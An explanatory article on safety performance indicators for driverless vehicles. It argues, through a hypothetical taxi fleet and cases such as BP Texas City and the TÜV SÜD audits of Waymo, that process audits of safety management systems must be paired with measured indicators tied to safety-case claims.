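# Safety performance indicators for deployed autonomous vehicles, and why process audits alone are not enough

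## Automated driving, safety cases and safety indicators: the background

A safety performance indicator (SPI) for a driverless vehicle is a measurement with a threshold. When the measurement crosses the threshold, a particular claim about the vehicle's safety is in doubt and someone has to investigate. Companies use SPIs to monitor vehicles that already carry passengers or freight on public roads. In a process audit, an auditor examines whether the company has the procedures it should have and whether its staff follow them. Vehicle law has begun to require both monitoring and audits. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and monitor how their vehicles perform after deployment.

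### Who drives, and who answers for the driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the industry's "levels", reserves the term for Levels 3 to 5 on its scale of 0 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to be ready, because an ADS that cannot continue performs a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, usually by stopping the vehicle somewhere reasonably safe. Driverless taxis are Level 4 vehicles.

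Level 4 vehicles work only inside an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that developers built the ADS to handle. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that collects parts at a sea port and takes them along prescribed roads, in daylight only, to a distribution centre 30 miles away. An ODD's limits can be less clear in practice, because conditions can change while the vehicle is moving, as when rain starts or lane markings fade. An ADS may be able to use its map and the car ahead to get through a short stretch without lane lines, but not a long one.

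When no human is driving, questions about a bad manoeuvre fall on several organisations rather than starting with the driver. The developer writes the automated driving system (ADS). The vehicle manufacturer, which may be the same company, builds the car. The fleet operator runs the daily service, including charging, cleaning, repairs and often remote staff. An auditor examines these companies' procedures, and a regulator decides whether the vehicles may be on the road.

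SAE International distinguishes remote driving, where a distant person steers and brakes, from remote assistance, where that person only supplies information or advice and the ADS keeps driving. In its example of assistance, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. If the bag had not been empty, the mistake would have been partly the operator's, even though no human was driving.

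Governments have not settled how to divide these responsibilities. California holds the manufacturer responsible. Since July 2026, its police have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. In *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) calls the manufacturer "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". The company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV can also impose limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*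 (2026).

Other proposals give the operator a larger share of responsibility. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, a British proposal, has the regulator set minimum monitoring requirements for both manufacturers and operators, while the manufacturer writes the safety case. At a meeting in October 2026, the European Commission proposed separating design responsibilities from operational ones in the UN rules. British officials at the meeting considered approving an automated driving system (ADS) separately from the vehicle, and listed unclear legal responsibility as one of the difficulties. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises the Commission's paper and the British one.

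### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the idea to British rules of the 1980s that required chemical plants to explain in writing how they controlled their hazards. The argument is structured as a tree with a claim at the top, which is a statement that must be true for the argument to hold. This claim divides into sub-claims, which divide further until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly.

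Here is a small one for a taxi that approaches crossings at up to 50 km/h. The figures are illustrative.

- Claim: the vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings.
  - It detects a pedestrian at the crossing from at least 35 m away. Evidence: detection results on recorded approaches, by day and night, which human reviewers have labelled.
  - It predicts whether the pedestrian will step into the road. Evidence: a comparison of the system's predictions with what pedestrians in the recordings went on to do.
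  - It brakes in time. Evidence: track tests with a moving dummy, on dry and wet surfaces.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has done much to bring safety cases to automated driving. His *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) uses a similarly shaped tree, with "System avoids pedestrians" at the top.

The sub-claims depend on one another. At 50 km/h the taxi covers 13.9 m every second. If it needs half a second to judge the pedestrian's intention and apply the brakes, it travels 7 m in that time. Braking at 6 m/s² on a dry road then takes v²/2a, or 16 m, for a total of 23 m. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the total is 31 m. Detecting the pedestrian at 35 m leaves a margin in both cases. Detection at 28 m would be enough on the dry road, but on the wet road the taxi would enter the crossing before stopping.

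So the top claim depends on things the tree does not mention, such as clean lenses and decent tyres. Wagner and Carlan borrow the distinction between validity and soundness from logic. An argument is valid if its premises, when true, give enough confidence in the conclusion. To be sound, its premises must also be true. A reviewer can check validity at a desk before launch, but the argument can later become unsound, even if nobody edits the document, because the street or the vehicle changes.

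The same authors distinguish evidence from SPIs on this basis, although both may consist of numbers and thresholds. Evidence supports a claim, and engineers mostly gather it before an assessment. An SPI is meant to detect when the claim is false, and it continues to serve that purpose for as long as the vehicles are on the road.

### Managing safety, and drifting from the plan

Companies organise the work of keeping the premises true through a safety management system (SMS), which is the set of policies, roles and procedures they use to find and control safety risks. For example, if a remote assistant notices that taxis keep stopping unusually late at one crossing, the SMS determines who receives that report, who judges the risk and who has the authority to route the fleet around the crossing until engineers have fixed the fault.

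Wichner, Wishart and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Safety Management System for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry*, find that American transport rules on safety management systems have four parts in common: safety policy, risk management, assurance (checking that the controls work) and promotion (mostly training and communication). Shipping was the first transport industry to introduce such rules, with an international code in 1993. Aviation followed in 2006, when the International Civil Aviation Organization published its first safety management manual. European Union law has set requirements for driverless car manufacturers' safety management systems since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

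It is hard to establish how much an SMS improves safety. Wichner, who works at Waymo, and his co-authors cite airline figures with 44% fewer accidents in 2015–2023 than in 2005–2014. That appears to be a raw count, and the later period includes the pandemic years, when airlines flew far less. In American public transit, which also has SMS rules, reportable safety events rose from 389 to 512 per 100 million vehicle miles between 2012 and 2021. Neither comparison separates the effect of the SMS from other changes over those years.

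A process audit checks whether an organisation has the required procedures and follows them. At a taxi depot, the auditor might ask for the sensor-cleaning procedure, read a month of cleaning logs and talk to the night shift. None of these steps measures how far away the taxis detect pedestrians.

The night shift also illustrates practical drift, the gradual departure of real operations from what the approved design and procedures assume. Suppose the safety case assumes that staff clean every lens each night. As the fleet grows, a queue forms at the wash bay, and staff begin to clean each car every third night. The taxis come back undamaged, so after some months this becomes the depot's normal practice. Meanwhile, dirt has cut detection distance from 35 m to 28 m, which causes no incidents as long as the weather stays dry.

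### Lagging and leading indicators

A lagging indicator counts harm already done. For the crossing claim, it would be the number of pedestrians the taxis have struck at crossings. A leading indicator measures precursors of harm. An obvious one here is the share of approaches on which a taxi first detected the pedestrian at less than 35 m. In the depot example, the leading indicator starts to rise within days of the change in cleaning, while the lagging indicator stays at zero until a taxi strikes a pedestrian on a wet evening.

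Wagner and Carlan attach lagging indicators to claims near the top of the tree and leading indicators to claims deeper down, where a failed sensor or a missed detection belongs. They count near hits and traffic violations as lagging, whereas the European Commission, in another October 2026 paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, counts near misses as leading. The Commission's classification is easier to apply because any event in which nobody was hurt and nothing was hit is a precursor.

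Lagging indicators measure the outcomes people care about, such as serious crashes, but these are so rare that a small fleet can go a long time without one whether or not it is safe. Data on leading indicators accumulate quickly, but someone has to show that the indicators predict harm.

The shortage of crash data is worst at launch. Wagner and Carlan accept that no company can prove an acceptable crash rate before its vehicles have driven enough miles. In their framework, the company bases its decision to launch on its engineering, testing and safety culture. Every SPI must meet its threshold on the first day, but there is too little data at that point to give much confidence, and monitoring after launch is supposed to supply the rest. On this view, a company that measures carelessly after launch has an incomplete safety argument.

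### From aviation to UL 4600

The term "safety performance indicator" (SPI) comes from aviation safety management. An airline might count unstable landing approaches per thousand flights and open an investigation when the rate passes an alert level. The automated driving industry adopted the idea and tied each indicator to a claim in a safety case, chiefly through the ANSI/UL 4600 standard.

Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives the standard's history. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A month later Michael Wagner, then chief executive of the safety firm Edge Case Research, spoke at an event held by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American standards body, and a UL manager began discussing a standard with him. Koopman became the lead technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts from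 developers, insurers, government, universities and consumer groups voted to approve the text, and UL published it on 1 April 2020. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) records the March 2023 release of the third edition, which added trucks. That edition was still the latest in the American National Standards Institute's catalogue in mid-2026.

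UL 4600 is a standard for judging the safety argument for a product, not for testing the product itself. Most of the first edition's 281 pages are prompts about things a team might have forgotten, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to the detection of black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. UL states that the standard contains no performance criteria and no acceptable level of risk. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), gives criteria for deciding whether a safety case is acceptable but prescribes no overall design process. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

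Conformance with ANSI/UL 4600 requires a self-assessment by people with the technical knowledge and a second assessment by an independent assessor, who may work for the same company. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Two companies could therefore both conform and have quite different safety records on the road. The standard addresses this gap through measurement. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 makes SPIs mandatory so that a company keeps checking whether its safety case still holds and acts when it finds a violation.

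### An invented fleet

A hypothetical fleet makes rates and thresholds easier to follow. If an operator has 1,000 driverless taxis and each drives 200 km a day, the fleet covers 200,000 km a day, or 73 million km a year. That is a realistic size. According to the California State Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles (99 million km) in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

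Exposure is the amount of driving over which safety engineers count events, and it determines how soon they can learn from those counts. In this fleet, an event that happens once per million kilometres occurs about every five days on average, while one that happens once per 100 million kilometres occurs about every sixteen months.

Suppose this operator has the pedestrian tree, a safety case that an independent assessor has signed, and an SMS that has passed its audit. At one depot, however, the night shift has quietly stopped cleaning the lenses every night. The taxis still yield at nearly every crossing, and nobody has been hurt. How could the operator, and an outsider, find out that the claim is no longer true?

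## What a process audit checks and what it leaves unmeasured

Suppose the operator keeps 200 of its 1,000 taxis at each of five depots, and an outside auditor examines its safety management system once a year. One night shift now cleans the lenses only every third night. The auditor could miss this, depending on which depots she visits, whom she talks to and what the staff have written in the log.

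### A year's audit of the taxi operator

The auditor and the company first agree on which sites and activities to audit, and against which standard or regulation. This scope might include maintenance, remote assistance, incident reporting and software releases. The auditor's findings apply only to what is in scope. If a contractor runs the wash bay and the scope excludes contractors, the report will not cover lens cleaning.

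Next the auditor asks for documents, such as the safety policy, the hazard log, training records, the cleaning procedure and the checklist for releasing software. From these she can confirm that a procedure exists, that someone with authority approved it and that it covers the subjects the standard lists. She cannot tell whether nightly cleaning is often enough, because that depends on how quickly dirt shortens the detection distance, which engineers need data to determine.

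The auditor then goes to see the work for herself. In *The process safety audit*, Allford reports a European Process Safety Centre survey of how its members gather audit evidence. The members are large multinationals that run hazardous plants. All of them read documents and watch work in progress, and all but one also interview staff. Interviews show whether people know the procedure and, if they speak freely, whether they follow it. A cleaner might well mention the queue at the wash bay, but he works at night, and Allford notes that auditors have trouble reaching shift workers and seeing infrequent, high-risk activities such as plant start-ups. One member company carries out some audits at 24 hours' notice, which gives its auditors a better chance of seeing an ordinary shift.

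The auditor also samples records. A depot's cleaning log gains 200 entries a night, or 6,000 a month, and she reads perhaps 30 of them. If a share p of the entries is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n contains no faulty entry is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 entries, that chance is 4% when one entry in ten is faulty and 74% when one in a hundred is, so a small sample usually catches common faults but often misses rare ones. The depot's night shift regularly skips two-thirds of the cleaning. If it logs only the cleaning it does, two-thirds of the entries are blank and she will notice at once. If it ticks every box regardless, all 30 entries will look correct, and reading all 6,000 would not reveal the skipped cleaning.

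An auditor reports her findings as grades. In the *WHS self insurer audit report template* from Comcare, the Australian government's workplace safety authority, the auditor rates each criterion as conformance or non-conformance. She can add an "observation" for a one-off or minor deviation, which the company must also correct. The report is a summary, and the detailed record stays on the auditor's file. An outsider who reads the report therefore sees how well the company met each criterion, but little of the evidence and nothing about how a deviation affects the driving.

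Audit findings lead to corrective actions. In the University of Queensland's fairly typical procedure, *Audit health and safety practices*, managers receive a draft and agree on a plan and dates with the auditors "through discussion and negotiation". The auditors then validate each action before closing it. At the depot, the plan might be to retrain the night shift and have a supervisor countersign the log. The auditor closes the item when she has seen the training records and the countersignatures. She has then established that the company did what it promised, but nobody has yet checked that the taxis again detect pedestrians at 35 m, because the finding did not cover detection distance.

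A company that passes the audit receives a certificate or a statement of conformity. This means that, at the time of the visit and within the agreed scope, the required procedures existed and staff appeared to follow them. In *Evaluating Safety Management Effectiveness* (2021), MITRE, a non-profit that advises American government agencies, calls auditing necessary for establishing compliance with minimum criteria. But it says a company needs separate evaluations to find out whether its safety programme is reducing risks to an acceptable level.

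### Why a sound process can still produce a bad driver

A process audit examines the people, procedures, reviews and training meant to make a vehicle safe, but it doesn't measure how the vehicle behaves. This gap would matter little if getting those things right reliably produced safe behavior, and engineers had decent grounds for relying on that with older kinds of software.

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, 2017) explains why software safety standards rely mainly on the quality of the development process. Testing alone cannot show that a system almost never fails, because the tests would take impractically long. To show with 95% confidence that some kind of crash happens less than once per 100 million km, the hypothetical fleet would have to drive about 300 million km without one. That would take four years, during which the software would change many times. The standards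 therefore require engineers to write down what the software must do, design it to do that, review the code and trace every requirement to a test. Testing then "validates process execution", as Koopman puts it, and a failed test matters mainly as evidence that an earlier step let a bug through.

The reasoning works well for a brake controller. An engineer can specify that the brakes must reach full pressure within 150 milliseconds of a command, and a colleague can read the code and judge whether they will.

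Koopman gives two reasons why it fails for automated driving. First, nobody can write a complete set of requirements, because there are too many combinations of situations and faults. Second, developers commonly build parts of the system with machine learning, which hides both requirements and design. After training, they know what the component does with the inputs they have tried, but in general not what it will do with others. For example, a trained pedestrian detector consists of millions of numbers, with no line of code about pedestrians for a reviewer to check. If the system keeps adapting after release, the version on the road also differs from the one the engineers validated.

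A team can follow every step of its process and still build a taxi that fails to detect some people. For example, two trained reviewers might label each image, a supervisor might check a tenth of their work, and an auditor might find that all of this was done correctly. If very few of the images show people holding umbrellas at dusk, the detector may still be poor at recognising them. The auditor would have no deviation to report, because everyone followed the procedure.

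A defender of audits can answer that the procedure was a bad one, and that a competent auditor would ask how the company looks for situations missing from its data. Auditors should ask this, but they can establish only that the company searches, and perhaps that it searches sensibly. The only way to estimate how much the search has missed is to measure how often the vehicles meet something they handle badly.

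The objection is also much weaker for some parts of the system than for others. Koopman's own remedy in 2017 was to surround the learned components with "safety envelopes", boundaries that conventional software can check while the vehicle drives. A monitor might calculate whether the taxi can still stop before the crossing. Engineers can specify and review that monitor in the traditional way, so an outsider can learn a good deal from a process audit of their work, as they can from audits of lens cleaning, tyre changes and the training of remote assistants. A process audit remains weak evidence about perception, and the envelope depends on perception too, because a monitor that receives no report of a pedestrian will calculate that the road is clear.

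Like the airline and transit figures, the chemical industry's record does not settle how strongly process and outcome are linked. Wichner and colleagues cite the American Chemistry Council, whose members had 282 process safety incidents in 2011 and 189 in 2022. The industry credits this one-third fall partly to its safety management practices, but there is no comparison group. They also discuss Boeing, which committed to an SMS in 2019 after the 737 MAX accidents and then had further safety and quality problems. They use the case mainly to ask why regulators had not required manufacturers to have an SMS sooner. Good process seems likely to help on average, but an average effect across an industry is not enough to infer the safety of one company's vehicles from its audit result.

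### Timing, sampling and judgement

If audits are annual, a problem that starts at a random time will go on for an average of six months before the next one. The 200 taxis at the bad depot drive a combined 40,000 km a day, so they would cover about 7.3 million km in that time. If the operator releases software every two weeks, the auditor is present for only one of the 26 versions put on the road each year.

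An auditor can reasonably audit the release procedure instead of inspecting every software version, because the procedure applies to all of them and changes slowly. But this audit does not cover changes that never pass through the procedure, such as a junction the city has repainted or a new kind of delivery scooter. It also does not detect practical drift, in which staff change what they do without updating the written procedure.

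The company could instead have someone check the cleaning records every week. If that person counts missed cleanings and compares the count with a limit tied to the detection claim, the check is closer to a safety performance indicator than to an audit. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) allows process measurements as SPIs and gives maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs as one example.

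Auditors also sample sites and people. If the auditor picks two of the five depots at random, she has a 60% chance of missing the one with dirty lenses. In the survey that Allford reports, most companies leave such choices to the audit team, some give it a sampling plan and the rest pick at random. An experienced auditor can beat chance by going to the depot that grew fastest, but she can also do worse than chance. Allford describes auditors who concentrate on questions that exposed weaknesses at other sites, and auditors drawn to whatever is loud, recent or easy to see. I would not rank sampling high among the objections to audits, because a company can fix much of the problem by making more visits and choosing some of the sample at random, although cost is the main obstacle.

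Two competent auditors can disagree about whether training is "adequate". In comments on the draft UN rules, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the trade association of the companies that make most vehicles sold in the United States, objects that process regulation depends on the people who apply it and that bringing in a third party does not remove the subjectivity. It adds that the draft specified neither the auditors' qualifications nor how often they should audit. Over half the companies in Allford's survey use only staff from their other sites as auditors. These insiders know where to look but may sympathise too readily with the people they audit.

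Indicators also involve judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as late detection and where the threshold lies. But once they have written those decisions down, two people with the same data should get the same answer, unlike in a process audit.

### Paperwork, and what accident investigators found

Documents are easier to check than work, and this affects what auditors find. *Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* describes a field test of safety checklists on twelve activities in two building projects. Of the 144 applicable items, 100 were satisfactory, for a score of 69%. Forty of the 44 deviations were inadequate documentation. If those documents had been adequate, the score would have been 97% with no change to the building site. The checklists called for documents where observation and interviews could not establish whether a safeguard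 was adequate, so the poor documentation may have concealed real weaknesses. Someone who saw only the 69% score could not tell whether the site was dangerous or only its paperwork was deficient.

Corrective actions can show the same tendency. Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined 327 of them in their paper *Audit masquerade*. Hutchinson discussed the research on the podcast The Safety of Work, and the episode notes describe a weak connection between audits and physical safety improvements. He answered "Possibly, but it depends" when asked whether audits improve the safety of work.

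Companies also have reasons to protect the audit score itself. Allford cites critics who point out that bonuses and site rewards often depend on audit results, and he lists a published guide for managers on taking control of an audit from the auditors.

After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel chaired by James Baker reviewed the company's American refineries. In its 2007 report, quoted by Allford, the panel wrote that BP's audits focused on compliance and on whether legally required management systems were in place. It saw no sign that BP used the audits to make sure those systems delivered the safety performance the company wanted. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reached a similar conclusion about the Buncefield fuel depot, which burned later in 2005. Auditors there had asked whether a system existed, but had not checked whether staff used it or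 whether it worked.

Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) examined the safety case for a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had finished the safety case not long before, with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported the work without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. A reviewer who read the file would have found the open hazards, so the accident is weak evidence against document checks themselves.

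Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, collected passages from 44 major accident reports in which investigators said what an audit could have done but did not, and sorted them into nine kinds of failure. Some auditors misjudged how serious a threat was, or did too little about a known problem that was getting worse. In other cases, people were confused about what the audit was for. Auditors also focused more on paperwork than on operations, and some audits "failed silently", meaning the auditors missed the threat and praised the company's performance in the same report.

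All of this evidence comes from places where something went badly wrong. A refinery where an auditor noticed the corroded valve in time doesn't get an accident report, so these studies cannot show how often audits fail. They do establish that a company can pass its audits while a serious hazard grows, and they describe how. The Baker panel still wanted better audits, and recommended that BP set up an effective system for auditing process safety performance.

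### TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo

Operators of driverless vehicles have begun to commission their own audits. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited two Waymo programmes over several months. The details below come from Waymo's own account.

TÜV SÜD reviewed the policy documents for Waymo's safety case programme, which cover how staff create claims, identify evidence and manage the process. It also interviewed several team members to check that they applied the policies consistently. It compared the programme with a best practice on safety case assessment from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for the structure and content of safety cases and similar arguments. Waymo reports that the programme met both.

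TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case, not how its vehicles drive. Waymo does not say that TÜV SÜD tested whether any particular claim in the safety case is true, and its announcement contains no findings, corrective actions or driving data. A company could have an excellent procedure for creating safety claims and still make a false one, such as a claim about pedestrians at dusk.

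The audit of remote assistance came closer to measuring performance. TÜV SÜD examined training and working practices, watched operations on site for several days, and compared what it found with another AVSC best practice. Remote assistants answer requests from vehicles, so watching them work is a way to observe their output. But a few days of observation can easily miss rare errors. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, an observer who watches 500 requests has about a 5% chance of seeing one.

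An earlier review also covered some vehicle behaviour. Waymo (2024) had TÜV SÜD assess its programme for working with police and fire crews, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) quotes the company as saying that TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests of whether the vehicles recognise an officer's instructions and cope with an active accident scene. A third party can therefore examine vehicle behaviour if the scope includes it, but closed-course tests are weak evidence of how often the vehicles respond correctly in traffic.

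In the 2024 announcement, Waymo's head of safety best practices says that the company has spent years "informing industry best practices". This isn't improper, since the companies doing the work know most about it. But when an auditor confirms that a company meets a best practice the company helped shape, the result is less independent than the word "audit" suggests. Waymo also writes that the 2025 audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence", which is a much larger claim than the audit's scope can support.

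### Where audits do better than counting

An audit can be done at launch, before the service has produced any safety data. The auditor can establish whether the depots have trained staff, whether engineers can withdraw a bad software release and whether anyone has the authority to stop the service. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022), a study for Britain's transport department, recommends an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system (SMS) before approval and further audits during deployment, because the SMS determines whether the manufacturer is able to monitor its vehicles at all.

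Some hazards are also too rare to measure at any realistic fleet size. Suppose a power cut disables all of a city's traffic lights once in twenty years, and every taxi then needs remote help at once. An indicator for this event would read zero for two decades. An auditor can still calculate that with 1,000 taxis, 40 assistants on shift and one minute per request, the last taxi would wait 25 minutes. She can also ask where the taxis would stand while they wait and whether the company has ever rehearsed the event. For such hazards, examining the plan provides about the best evidence available, and the objection that this measures only inputs is weak because there are no outputs to measure.

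An audit can also check the quality of the indicators themselves. A count of zero late detections may mean that the taxis made none, or that the logging software stopped recording them. An auditor can find out by starting from records the logging system did not produce. Suppose she takes 30 passenger complaints about hard braking at crossings, each with a time and a vehicle number, and finds 24 of the events in the operator's database. A fifth of the events are missing, so if the complaints are representative, the true rate is about 25% higher than the reported one. A company also gains nothing by measuring SPI violations if it never follows them up, and the indicators can't show whether it does. The auditor can check this by picking several violations and asking who received each one, what they decided and what changed on the road.

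Outcome measures can also mislead if they track the wrong outcomes. The Baker panel found that BP had taken its improving personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. A good auditor would have questioned this, because injuries from slips and falls have little to do with the pressure in a distillation tower.

### The carmakers' conclusion, and the opposite one

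In its February 2026 comments to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation wrote that process regulation "does not establish a safety performance floor". This is correct, because a company can satisfy every requirement for policies, reviews and audits even if nobody has set a maximum crash rate or a minimum detection distance for its vehicles.

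The Alliance concludes from this that process rules should be lighter. It supports the principle of safety management and supported ratifying the UN rules, but it considers the SMS provisions a heavy administrative burden that overlaps with existing international standards, and it wants regulators to weigh the cost of the audits. It would rather NHTSA focus on monitoring vehicles after deployment and acting when problems appear, but it objects to parts of the proposed reporting, which it says would duplicate what American companies must already submit.

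No performance standard yet exists that could replace the process rules as a minimum safety requirement. The Alliance asks for objective performance requirements, but it also quotes NHTSA's statement that the "data, methods, and metrics" for such standards "do not yet exist", and it considers the UN benchmark of a competent and careful human driver impossible to quantify at present. If regulators relaxed the process rules now, they would give up an imperfect safeguard before its replacement was ready. The Alliance also keeps a role for audits. It suggests document reviews and audits as an alternative to government approval before deployment, and an audit of the manufacturer's testing as a possible alternative to confirmatory tests by the authorities.

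Perren and colleagues accept the same limitation but draw the opposite conclusion. They keep the audit and add monitoring in use, mainly to confirm that the vehicles keep performing as well as the manufacturer said they would at approval. If an event shows that the safety case no longer holds, the manufacturer must tell the regulator immediately.

Their inference is the better one. Audits set no performance floor, which is a reason to measure performance. It becomes a reason to audit less only once the measurements are good enough to replace some of the auditing. If process rules were relaxed at the depot with the dirty lenses, nobody would ask to see the cleaning log, and there would be nothing else to check unless the operator had also started recording how far away its taxis detect pedestrians.

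## Deriving indicators from the claims in a safety case

Suppose the taxi operator decides to start tracking safety indicators. Its taxis already produce a lot of data, from tyre pressures to the confidence of every detection. The operator has to pick the few measurements that would reveal a false claim in its safety case, and decide in advance which values should start an investigation.

### What makes a metric an SPI

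The first edition of UL 4600 defined SPIs broadly, as performance metrics specifically related to safety, and people were tempted to use the name for metrics that had little to do with safety. In 2021 Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane proposed a narrower definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. They defined an SPI as "a metric supported by evidence that uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim" of the safety case. The 2023 edition of UL 4600 has the same definition.

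The metric is usually a rate, such as incidents per million kilometres, but it can also describe the quality of a design or process, such as serious defects per thousand lines of code. "Supported by evidence" means that somebody measured the value, so a failure rate calculated from theory does not qualify. The threshold determines whether the value is acceptable. Koopman and Kane give the example of a camera that misses 1% of objects. Whether that rate is good enough depends on what the other sensors catch and where the vehicle drives, so the 1% means little until someone has worked out how many misses the safety case can tolerate. A result "conditions a claim" when it supports a particular claim or counts against it.

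A metric without a threshold or a claim is only a key performance indicator (KPI). Koopman and Kane give the example of how smoothly a vehicle takes corners. Passengers care about smoothness, and jerky control may or may not correlate with a higher crash rate. Smoothness remains a KPI unless someone argues for that connection in the safety case and sets a threshold.

The same metric can be a KPI in one company and an SPI in another. For example, a manager can use the number of remote assistance requests per 1,000 km to plan shifts. If the safety case claims that 40 assistants can answer every request within 30 seconds, engineers can calculate the request rate above which that claim is no longer true. The metric is then an SPI, because it is tied to a safety claim and has a threshold.

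Airlines use the term more loosely than UL 4600 does. *Unleashing SPIs* (Pierobon, 2016) quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of an SPI as a "data-based safety parameter", which doesn't mention a claim. An airline's indicator can show that something has changed, but when a UL 4600 indicator is violated, the engineer also knows which part of the safety argument to re-examine.

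### Why a good reading does not prove the claim

An SPI violation puts the claim in doubt. Koopman and Kane treat it as showing that the claim is false, which is slightly too strong because a sensor may be out of calibration or a few events may have come close together by chance. An SPI that stays on the right side of its threshold is even weaker evidence that the claim is true, since, as Ratiu and colleagues point out, the claim can still be false.

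One reason an SPI can miss a problem is that it averages over the whole fleet. Suppose the operator allows one late braking per 10,000 km, where late braking means a stop for a pedestrian that requires deceleration above 4 m/s². The fleet drives 200,000 km a day, so its limit is 20 a day. The depot with the dirty lenses records 11 and the other four depots record two each, so the fleet total of 19 is within the limit. But each depot's taxis drive only 40,000 km a day, which allows four late brakings, so this depot has nearly three times as many as it should. The operator could catch this by also applying the threshold to each depot, although the smaller counts would be noisier.

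A long run without violations should still increase confidence in a claim, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) proposes a way to calculate by how much. For a claim with r observations in its favour and s against, the method sets belief at r/(r + s + W), disbelief at s/(r + s + W) and uncertainty at W/(r + s + W), where W is usually 2. The paper's example is a detector for construction cones. In tests before deployment it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then add uncertainty by hand because they cannot be sure how good the test data were.

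In simulated driving, one safety performance indicator counts a video frame as a violation when the detector misses more than a set share of the cones within a set distance. Frames are grouped into windows, and each window without violations raises confidence in the claim a little. A violation immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. This rule was chosen over ordinary Bayesian updating because it responds promptly. With simple counting, ten more misses would lower the belief only from 0.956 to 0.952, because the good record is so long.

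The size of the penalty is a design choice, however, so the resulting confidence should not be read as the probability that the claim is true. The simulator also has the position of every cone, whereas a taxi on a real street has no list of the pedestrians it should have seen, which is the main practical difficulty in measuring missed detections.

### Fleet indicators and on-board monitors

An SPI has a different purpose from an on-board monitor, such as one that tests whether a taxi can still stop before a crossing. The monitor checks one vehicle many times a second and can trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre. People use an SPI to detect that their safety case may be wrong, which is often a problem no single vehicle could do anything about. Koopman and Kane imagine a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. A single incident may be the one the budget allows for, so only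 the history of the whole fleet can show whether there have been too many.

The monitor's activations are a good metric. Koopman's blog post *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics* (2020) recommends measuring how often vehicles use their fallbacks and how often the fallbacks work. Suppose each taxi needs a fallback every 10,000 km, or 20 times a day across the fleet. If fallbacks work 99% of the time, as the safety case might assume, one fails every five days, but if they work 90% of the time, two fail every day.

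### What chapter 16 of UL 4600 asks for

Ratiu and colleagues trace the standard's use of SPIs clause by clause. They report that Chapter 16 begins by requiring the company to build SPIs into the safety case. The next five clauses cover how to define the indicators, and a note in them rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. The remaining clauses cover collecting violations and metric data, using them to improve the vehicle, and using other data to check and improve how well the SPIs predict harm.

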